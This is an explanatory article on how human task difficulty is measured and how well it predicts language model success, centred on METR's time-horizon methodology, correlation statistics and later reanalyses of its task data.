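# Correlation between human task difficulty and language model success rates

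## How difficulty is measured for people and for models

The correlation between human task difficulty and language model success rates describes how far the tasks that people find hard are also the ones that models fail. To compute it, researchers measure how hard each task in a set is for people and how often models succeed at it, then calculate how closely the two are correlated. "Model" here covers both a bare language model and an agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps. The tasks, or items, range from one-line exam questions to programming jobs that take a full working day. A model's success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed, on one item or across a set.

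Much of the interest in this correlation comes from people who want to use human difficulty to measure models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argue that any single benchmark (a fixed set of items for testing models) soon reaches saturation, meaning that models succeed at nearly everything on it, and that a score on one benchmark is little guide to a score on another. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second question and an eight-hour engineering job on the same scale. METR uses these times to derive the time horizon, the human completion time at which a statistical model predicts that an AI model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Forecasters extrapolate that figure into the future.

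Safety evaluators also have a use for measures of human difficulty. Many AI developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities, but evaluators cannot run every dangerous task. If a model handles most tasks that take people an hour, evaluators would like to infer how it would do on one-hour tasks it has never attempted. That inference works only if tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models.

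"Difficulty" has several meanings. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) classifies measures of difficulty by whether they come from people or models, and by whether they are based on performance or judgement. Human performance measures include completion times and solve rates, while human judgements are collected as difficulty ratings. These human measures can conflict with one another.

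### Completion time

Human completion time is how long a qualified person takes to finish an item successfully. It reflects how much work an item takes and applies to almost any kind of task, but it depends heavily on who does the work.

Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience for most of their longer tasks and paid bonuses for success and for speed. They then took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms. For example, attempts of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, where the ordinary mean would give 75. They chose the geometric mean because human times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and because it predicted model success better.

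The time ratings are based only on successful attempts, and 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Some people got bored or lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early on hard tasks and moving on. These reasons don't apply to models, so it is reasonable to leave failures out. But leaving them out biases the ratings downwards, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If the quick people finish in two hours and everyone else quits after six, the task is rated at two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) instead adjusts the estimated duration for the human success rate where data on it exist.

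Familiarity matters even more. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code repository to resolve some of its issues. One fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that its durations probably overstate how long an expert would take on the job. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that top engineers would be faster than its contractors, and that different conventions for human times could shift the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

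If experts would need only a tenth of the recorded time for every task, the order of the tasks and the correlation between model success and the logarithm of time would stay the same. Errors that vary between tasks can distort the correlation, and a slowdown of 5 times on one issue and 18 times on another is a large variation.

Some task lengths are estimated rather than timed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that uses both kinds of length. Kwa and colleagues ran a small check on such estimates using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that annotators had sorted into time bands. Four issues from the "under 15 minutes" band took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours. Six issues is a very small sample, but it is plausible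 that people underestimate small jobs when they imagine an engineer who already knows the code, because someone new to the code spends most of a small job finding their way around it.

### Solve rates

The human solve rate is the share of people in a stated group who get an item right. Exam boards have used it for decades. It suits short items that everyone attempts under the same conditions. It also reflects difficulty that completion time does not, since a trick question takes ten seconds whether or not a person falls for the trick.

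A solve rate means little unless we know who was tested, since the same algebra question may be routine for engineering students and impossible for ten-year-olds. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) object that many of the human scores published beside model scores come from groups chosen for convenience, such as crowd workers for MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam for models) and six university students for MATH (a set of competition problems). Results from such groups do not generalize to any wider population. Their comparison used items from an international study of school mathematics, with data from 56 populations.

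Measured difficulty also depends on how many people try each item. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped its items by how many of three human judgments were correct. The accuracy of one mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, rose from 17.8% on the items that all three judgments missed to 46.8% on those that all three got right, so difficulty for people and difficulty for the model were clearly related. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three missed. Many of those items are probably hard for people and easy for the model, but some may be ordinary items that three people happened to miss. If 60% of people would solve an item, there is a 6% chance that three people would all miss it (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

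Large samples almost eliminate this problem. With 5,000 test-takers, chance error in a solve rate is under one percentage point. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, reports that English primary-school tests are trialled with around a thousand pupils before live use, and that for the 2017 mathematics test, item difficulties from the trial and the live test correlated at about 0.98.

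### Ratings by experts

A difficulty rating is a judgement of how hard an item is, made without timing or scoring any attempts. Ratings take little effort to collect, and they can cover items that nobody has tried yet. Experts may estimate the percentage of students who will succeed, give a number from 1 to 10, or say which of two items is harder. Occasionally a model supplies some of the ratings. In Omni-Math, a benchmark of competition mathematics, some ratings come from a forum of enthusiasts, and GPT-4o produced the rest using the forum's ratings as examples. Ballon and colleagues still count the whole set as human labels.

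Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, review decades of studies and find correlations from about 0 to 0.9 between expert ratings of difficulty and difficulty measured from real response data. Pooled ratings from several judges have reached 0.72 to 0.83. Single judges vary far more, from 0.40 to 0.85 within one study, and another study found correlations below 0.50 for groups of judges despite extensive training. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, argue that earlier results were mostly disappointing because judges rated each item on its own, and that judges do better when they compare items.

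Benton tested that idea on six mathematics papers from the GCSE, the exam that English pupils sit at about 16. Each paper had more than 5,000 candidates, enough to establish the true difficulty of every item almost exactly. The correlation between expert comparisons and true difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. For comparison, Benton drew single candidates at random and used each one's marks to estimate difficulty. One candidate's marks usually did about as well as the experts, and the marks of five candidates were virtually certain to do better.

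University teachers did even worse in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025). Three professors estimated what percentage of students would answer each of 112 true/false exam questions correctly, on two machine learning courses. They knew the subject and had the correct answers, though none had taught these courses. Their rank correlations with the real results ranged from −0.01 to 0.24. Averaging their estimates did not help, giving correlations of −0.02 on one exam and 0.17 on the other. Averaging cancels independent errors, but the professors agreed moderately with one another while misjudging what students found hard, which suggests that they shared wrong ideas about difficulty.

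A weak correlation between expert ratings and model success is poor evidence that models and people find different tasks difficult, because the ratings may be wrong about what people find difficult.

### Item response theory

Raw success rates are also a weak measure of difficulty because they depend on who attempted the item. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children's tests adapted to each child, so only the stronger children saw the hard questions. If only able eleven-year-olds see a fraction problem, its solve rate will make it look easier than it is.

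Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of items and the ability of respondents together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest form is a statistical model that bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and only the gap between them counts. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%. Take three imaginary models and four imaginary items:

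| | Item 1 (difficulty −2) | Item 2 (difficulty 0) | Item 3 (difficulty 1) | Item 4 (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability −1) | 73% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Model B (ability 1) | 95% | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Model C (ability 3) | 99% | 95% | 88% | 50% |

In practice, the analyst starts with a record of passes and failures and looks for the abilities and difficulties that make that record most probable. Respondents don't need to attempt every item, because the estimates account for which items each respondent attempted. By assuming how ability varies in a population, the analyst can also convert a Rasch difficulty into an expected solve rate, as Kolesnikova and colleagues do for Dutch schoolchildren.

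The Rasch formula assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for all respondents, as every row of the table shows. Fang and colleagues describe more complex versions that give each item a discrimination parameter (how sharply success rises with ability) and a guessing parameter, since someone who guesses on a four-option question is still right about a quarter of the time.

The formula can estimate the difficulty of the same items from people's answers or from those of a collection of models. Both sets of estimates may be sound, but whether they correlate is an empirical question. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between them on most of its datasets. Kwa and colleagues keep the S-shaped curve but replace the difficulty with the logarithm of the time people take. This gives them a readable scale in hours and minutes,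 but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### Correlation coefficients

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orderings agree.

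Suppose that people take 2 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 8 hours over the four items in the table. Model B's success rates fall steadily, from 95% to 12%, so Spearman's correlation between human time and success is exactly −1. Pearson's correlation with time in minutes is −0.90, because the 8-hour item lies far from the others and the points don't fall on a line. With the logarithm of time it is −0.99. If people instead took an hour over item 2 and 15 minutes over item 3, Spearman's figure would weaken to −0.8. (The sign is negative because harder items bring fewer successes. Authors often flip it, so that agreement between people and models comes out positive.)

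R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve accounts for. For a straight line with one predictor, it equals the square of the correlation coefficient r, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R-squared of 0.25. Readers comparing studies need to check which of the two each study reports.

Coarse rating scales are a smaller problem. When many items share the same rating, the ties keep the correlation with a continuous measure below 1 even if the order agrees perfectly. Ballon and colleagues note this effect, but in their data real disagreement lowered the correlation more than ties did.

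All these statistics require both human and model results to vary across items. In the study by Tan and colleagues, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every retained mathematics item correctly, so their results could not correlate with the items' difficulty for children. When a model answers nearly every item correctly, the correlation depends on a few failures, some of which may come from faulty questions.

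### Noise, range and grouping

Three features of a study can change its correlation a great deal while the underlying relation between people and models stays the same.

Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items, with the rest being noise. If the errors on the two sides are independent, then

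observed r = true r × √(human reliability × model reliability)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the human measure and 0.9 for the model measure, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.63. With these reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.79. This maximum is called the noise ceiling, and the observed 0.63 is much closer to it than to 1.

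Researchers often estimate the ceiling by splitting the human sample in two at random and correlating the halves. Each half is noisier than the full sample, so the result should be corrected for sample size. A correlation of 0.70 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.82 for the whole. Tan and colleagues made 1,000 such splits for the average difficulty of their six kinds of task. The best commercial models still agreed with the children significantly less than the two halves of the children agreed with each other, so noise in the children's data cannot explain the gap. The correction does not remove errors that people and models share. For example, a wrong answer key makes an item look hard for both and raises the correlation.

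The range of difficulty matters at least as much. Benton gives a simple illustration: add a few sums with single-digit numbers to a school-leaving exam, and the experts' correlation rises, because anyone can see that those items are easier. The reverse happens when a test contains only items of similar difficulty. If the spread of human difficulty shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation becomes

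new r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.57 when the spread is cut to a third.

Ratings of difficulty can correlate more strongly with solve rates when the tasks vary more in difficulty, even if the predictions are no more accurate. Benton compares two earlier studies of expert ratings, one with a correlation of about 0.80 and the other with 0.18. The solve rates in the first study were spread far more widely, but its predictions typically missed by 18.9 percentage points, against 16.9 in the second. For the same reason, a set of tasks like METR's, which take humans anywhere from one second to 30 hours, tends to produce a higher correlation than an exam in which every question was written for the same class.

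Grouping also raises correlations, often by a lot. An item-level correlation treats each item as one data point, whereas many published charts sort items into bands of human difficulty and plot the average success in each band. Averaging removes most of the scatter between items. For example, if 200 items have an item-level correlation of 0.5, and human and model difficulty are both normally distributed, sorting the items by human difficulty into ten bands of 20 will typically give band averages that correlate at about 0.93. Both figures are correct, but the grouped one describes the average trend, while predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular item requires the item-level one.

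Comparisons across the two levels are therefore misleading. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, found an average correlation of 0.46 between one model and another, measured on whole puzzles, and of 0.28 to 0.42 between models and people, measured on single words. These figures don't establish that models resemble each other more than they resemble people, because averaging over puzzles inflates correlations, according to the study.

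Tan and colleagues compared difficulty for children and models both across and within six kinds of task. The kinds that were hard for children were largely the ones that were hard for the larger models. Within a single kind, the correlations between children's and models' difficulty on individual items were mostly positive but small. The children did relatively better than the models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate mentally, but harder for the models.

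### From a correlation to a pair of items

Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into a bet. Pick two items at random, and note which one is harder for people. How often is that item also the harder one for models? If human and model difficulty both follow a normal distribution (strictly, a joint one), the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians and r the item-level correlation between the two difficulties. A correlation of zero gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to two items that lie far apart for people, by two standard deviations of human difficulty.

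| Correlation | R-squared | Agreement on two random items | Agreement on two items far apart for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 86% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 60% | 67% |

If human and model difficulty have a correlation of 0.5, which researchers in many fields would consider respectable, they rank one in three random pairs of items in opposite orders. Even at 0.9, human difficulty only weakly predicts which of two items is harder for models when people find them about equally hard. If the items are a quarter of a standard deviation apart in human difficulty, the order for models matches only about 64% of the time.

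## Human completion time and success on METR's software tasks

On METR's software tasks, models succeed less often at the tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about −0.9 between the logarithm of human completion time and average model success. With a correlation that strong, the task that takes people longer would also be the one models succeed at less often in about 86% of randomly chosen pairs. But this correlation uses success averaged over many models, on tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. A single model's results follow human time less closely.

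### The tasks and their timing

The 170 tasks come from three suites. Ninety-seven are from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven are from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that each take an expert about a working day. GPT-3, from 2020, scored zero on all of these, so Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 shorter tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), to measure the oldest models. Each is a single step in a developer's work and takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

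| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trades 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

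The timings come from more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST, people worked in the same software environment as the models. Starting and submitting a task there adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much for timing a two-second question. For SWAA, METR's own staff therefore answered through a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. For tasks with no successful attempts to average, such as 21 in HCAST, researchers estimated the length from test runs and similar tasks.

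All seven RE-Bench tasks are assigned a length of eight hours, because that is how long contractors had to get the best score they could. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. Differences in how hard the tasks are for people therefore change the pass mark but not the task length.

Recorded times also include activities that have little to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. That overhead probably doesn't make a task harder for a model. It may partly explain why Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

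Like models, people failed more often at longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the task length at which their contractors succeeded half the time, the same measure they use for models, and got about 1.5 hours, even though they paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because contractors had an incentive to give up early.

Several design choices favour a close match between human completion time and model success. Most HCAST tasks involve no images, and models can solve all of them by typing commands, without a mouse. This leaves out many tasks that are quick for people but awkward for models. Kwa and colleagues also dropped five of the 71 questions in the first draft of SWAA because more than one person got them wrong. Completion time would have rated these short questions as easy despite the errors.

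METR wrote the SWAA questions before any model had tried them, and the HCAST tasks aren't meant to be as hard as possible for models. Many benchmark builders instead keep only questions that the best current models miss. This removes the items that are easy for models, and with them much of the variation in model success that human difficulty could have predicted.

### What goes into the correlation

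Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, running each model about eight times on each task. They averaged each task's success rate over all the models and regressed that average on the logarithm of human completion time. R-squared is 0.83 in their chart and about 0.80 in their text, which correspond to correlations of −0.91 and −0.89. The fitted line falls by 0.07 for each unit of log time. The low success rates on eight-hour tasks suggest that this unit is a doubling, in which case each doubling of human time lowers average success by about seven percentage points.

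Averaging across models makes the fit much tighter than it would be for one model. Each task's average draws on over a hundred attempts, so luck in individual attempts almost disappears. Averaging also smooths out differences between models, such as one happening to know a particular software library that another doesn't. GPT-3 fails at every task that takes humans longer than a minute, and GPT-4 succeeds at nearly every task that takes them under 30 seconds, so neither model's results can correlate with time in those ranges. But the average success rate of weak and strong models falls steadily across the whole range.

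It is possible to estimate roughly how much this matters. Kwa and colleagues also measured how far models succeed at the same tasks, and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between one model and another. Suppose that every model's success rates vary by the same amount across tasks. Then, for k models,

average single-model r = r with the average × √((1 + (k − 1) × 0.73) / k)

With 16 models, the square root is 0.86, so a correlation of 0.90 with the average success rate implies a correlation of about 0.78 with a typical single model's success rate. R-squared drops from 0.81 to about 0.6. These figures are for success rates over eight attempts, and the result of a single attempt would be harder to predict.

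On this estimate, human completion time predicts a typical model's results about as well as another model's results do, even though it uses no information about models. But the average correlation of 0.73 between models includes pairs as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, whose results can't match closely because GPT-2 fails almost all but the easiest tasks. Results from two models of similar ability probably correlate more strongly.

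Human completion time doesn't fully explain why models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. For every model and task, Kwa and colleagues calculated how far the success rate was above or below the rate expected from the task's length, as a proportion of the expected rate. These deviations correlate between models at 0.38 on average, so when one model does unusually badly at a task for its length, others tend to as well.

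Another part of the correlation comes from the contrast between the suites, as their average success rates show.

| Model | SWAA (1–30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute–30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

Few tasks take humans between 30 seconds and about four minutes, and model success drops abruptly across this gap. Some of the drop may come from a change in format, because the shorter SWAA questions need one answer, often from a list of options, while the longer HCAST tasks need a series of actions with software tools. Without the SWAA questions, the range of human times would be much narrower, and the correlation would probably be lower.

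### From the correlation to the time horizon

To get a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a separate curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the human completion time of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. Their logarithms replace difficulty and ability in the Rasch formula, and the added β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result.

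The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. They also found that 80% horizons are typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If o3 fits this pattern, its 80% horizon is 22 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 5^β = 4 and β = 0.86. The odds of success on an eight-hour task would then be (110/480)^0.86, or about 0.28, which is a probability of 22%.

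| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 34% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 30 hours | 8% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. This imaginary model fails at more than a third of one-hour tasks and still succeeds at one in twelve tasks that take people 30 hours. So a model can fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon and succeed at longer ones. The real o3 succeeded at 40% of its attempts on RE-Bench, well above the 22% in the table, though that suite has only seven tasks.

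The time horizon is measured in human completion time, not the time a model spends working. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go, while a person would build it up in stages.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon, because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. If the suite's one-hour tasks happen to be easy for models, every model's horizon will be overestimated, but the trend will hardly change.

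METR also read a sample of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, the GPT-4 agent repeated an action that had already failed, while the o1 agent did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up on the task or submitting an answer too early. Repeating failed actions less often probably helped most on the tasks that take people longest, because those tasks have more steps at which an agent can make a mistake and need to recover.

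### Tasks of the same length

A model that succeeds 50% of the time on two-hour tasks could have an even chance at every one of them, or it could always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

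Chance can't produce this pattern. METR runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task in the band, it would succeed all six times on about 1.6% of them and fail all six times on another 1.6%. So these tasks differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5 even though they take people similar amounts of time. Knowing that a task takes people two hours is therefore little help in predicting whether GPT-5 can do it.

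Kwa and colleagues changed a task in a way that made it harder for people but easier for o1. In the original task, people and models search a set of files for a fact in "the AR report". In the modified version, the folders have random numbers for names, the files have meaningless names such as "final", and the instructions don't name the report. People took 53 minutes on the modified version, compared with 24 on the original, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it searched more widely and found the file more often. The experiment covers only one task, but the original version's difficulty for o1 came from how o1 searched, which human completion times would not have shown.

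Kwa and colleagues also looked for more general features that make tasks hard for their length. They had noticed that models struggle without clear feedback. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involve guessing a hidden function when each probe is costly.

METR's researchers listed 16 "messiness" factors, and two contractors and a researcher marked which of them each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The factors include a limited resource, irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes on its own, and no way to check an answer. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

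On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate about 8 percentage points below what the task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R-squared of 0.25). These effects are sizeable, but they may be weaker for other models, since Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness factors partly because they expected them to be hard for models at the time.

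Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so human time already reflects some of the effect of messiness, which strengthens the correlation. But METR's tasks are all fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues would give a task like writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. A collection of tasks with the full range of messiness could easily show a weaker correlation between human time and success, because tidy and messy tasks that both take two hours would count as equally hard.

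The rate of progress was similar for the tidier and the messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups.

### Contractors, maintainers and annotators

Kwa and colleagues also used the issues in METR's own code, which contractors resolved much more slowly than maintainers, to examine which group's times better predict what models can do. They gave three models six tasks from the repository, and maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, as if reviewing a colleague's changes.

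Four of the six have times from both groups. On one of these, a contractor spent 113 minutes and the result still needed changes before maintainers could accept it. For each of the other three fixes, maintainers needed about five minutes, while contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes (a geometric mean of 80). The curve from the example above (β = 0.86), combined with each model's own horizon, gives a rough predicted success rate for each time.

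| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted success at 5 minutes | Predicted success at 80 minutes | Average score on the three fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 63% | 13% | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 82% | 29% | 0.48 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 85% | 35% | 0.58 |

All three models scored closer to what contractor time would predict than to what maintainer time would, though o1 only slightly. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who concluded that time horizons correspond better to the work of a newcomer to the code than to that of an experienced maintainer. That makes sense, since the models were also new to the code. But the sample is only three fixes, and the scores include partial credit, so they aren't strictly success rates.

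The average also hides a spread like the one METR found for GPT-5. On a five-minute fix that added a missing step to create a folder, o1 averaged 0.875. On another five-minute fix, writing simple comments in ten files, the three models made about 30 attempts in total and never fully succeeded. Neither maintainer time nor contractor time would have predicted this difference. The contractors and models also failed for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to look them up, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

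The annotators' time bands in SWE-bench Verified raise a similar problem. To calculate time horizons from them, Kwa and colleagues assigned a typical time to each band, such as 3.9 minutes for "under 15 minutes" and 120 minutes for "one to four hours". In their small check, contractors averaged 33 and 132 minutes on issues in these two bands. So the assigned times were too low by a factor of about eight for the easy issues and about right for the harder ones.

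Errors like these can distort the time horizon even if they leave the order of tasks intact. A weak model that solves only the easiest issues is credited with tasks of about four minutes that would take a contractor half an hour. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For the stronger o1, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes. Because weaker models' horizons shrink most, progress looks faster than it was. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

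Anyone predicting whether a model will succeed at a task therefore needs to know whose time the estimate refers to. If a maintainer says a job takes ten minutes, the right figure to compare with a time horizon may be an hour or two.

### Longer tasks in 2026

Most of the tasks in the original suite took contractors eight hours or less, and models were soon able to complete them. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, according to the online post *METR Time Horizons*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR kept the same method of fitting a curve to human time.

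METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated. This makes the relation between human time and success harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

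The interval is so wide because the estimate depends on a few long tasks when a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter ones. To locate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs many tasks around that length, with a good mixture of successes and failures. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five. A few more successes or failures among these 19 would move the horizon by many hours.

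The human times for these long tasks are also less certain, since Cotra notes that they are more often guesses than measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. So for the strongest models, the correlation depends mainly on the tasks whose human difficulty is least certain.

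Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements again on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also has more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at those that call for judgement than at coding.

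*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is about 22 times o3's time horizon.

Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. If five people each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 4,000 hours, well over the 2,529 hours of timed attempts for the whole original suite, and many of the attempts would probably fail. METR will have to rely on estimates for some of these tasks, or on very few timings.

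One person's working time may also no longer be a good measure of difficulty for such long tasks. METR requires a task to be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that this distinction gets harder to draw as tasks grow. Several people can usually work on different parts of a month-long software project at the same time, but they can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test. If most such projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size.

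Cotra expects that this won't fully work, because splitting up a project well is itself a long task, and it helps if everyone understands the whole. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. On that measure, a year's work that divides neatly among 50 people might count as easier than a three-month problem that one person has to hold in their head.

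## Statistical reanalyses of METR's data

In METR's formula, each doubling of human completion time adds the same amount of difficulty, and a model has the same predicted chance of success on all tasks that take people equally long. METR publishes its data, so other statisticians have been able to test these assumptions. The most complete reanalysis is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. They analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, which METR sorts into 79 families of similar tasks.

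### A difficulty for every task

Nguyen and Fithian start from a version of the Rasch formula:

log(odds of success) = α − β × θ

Here α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty for models, and β is a constant that all models share. Nobody can observe θ directly. Nguyen and Fithian infer it from which models succeed at the task and from how long the task takes people, by splitting it into three parts:

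θ = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a smooth curve that can rise steeply or level off but never falls. All tasks in a family share the same family effect, and each task also has its own task effect. Both effects average to zero, and their typical size can vary with human time.

Suppose that f gives two-hour tasks an average difficulty of 1.0. If crosswords are 0.5 harder for models than their length suggests, and one two-hour crossword is 0.2 easier than the others, its difficulty is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. If f is a straight line and both effects are zero, the model is roughly METR's formula.

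The software estimates the difficulties from a provisional curve, refits the curve to those difficulties, and repeats until the values settle. To get a time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian then average a model's predicted success over all the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have, and find the length at which this average is 50%.

The reanalyses also had to account for repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If runs were independent and success depended only on human time, about 60% of model-task pairs would have all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Part of the excess must come from differences in difficulty between tasks that take humans the same time, like those METR found for GPT-5. But a model can also be unusually good or bad at a particular task, given its general ability and the task's general difficulty.

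Nguyen and Fithian therefore allow a model's runs on the same task to be correlated, which gives repeated runs less weight. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, six runs would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

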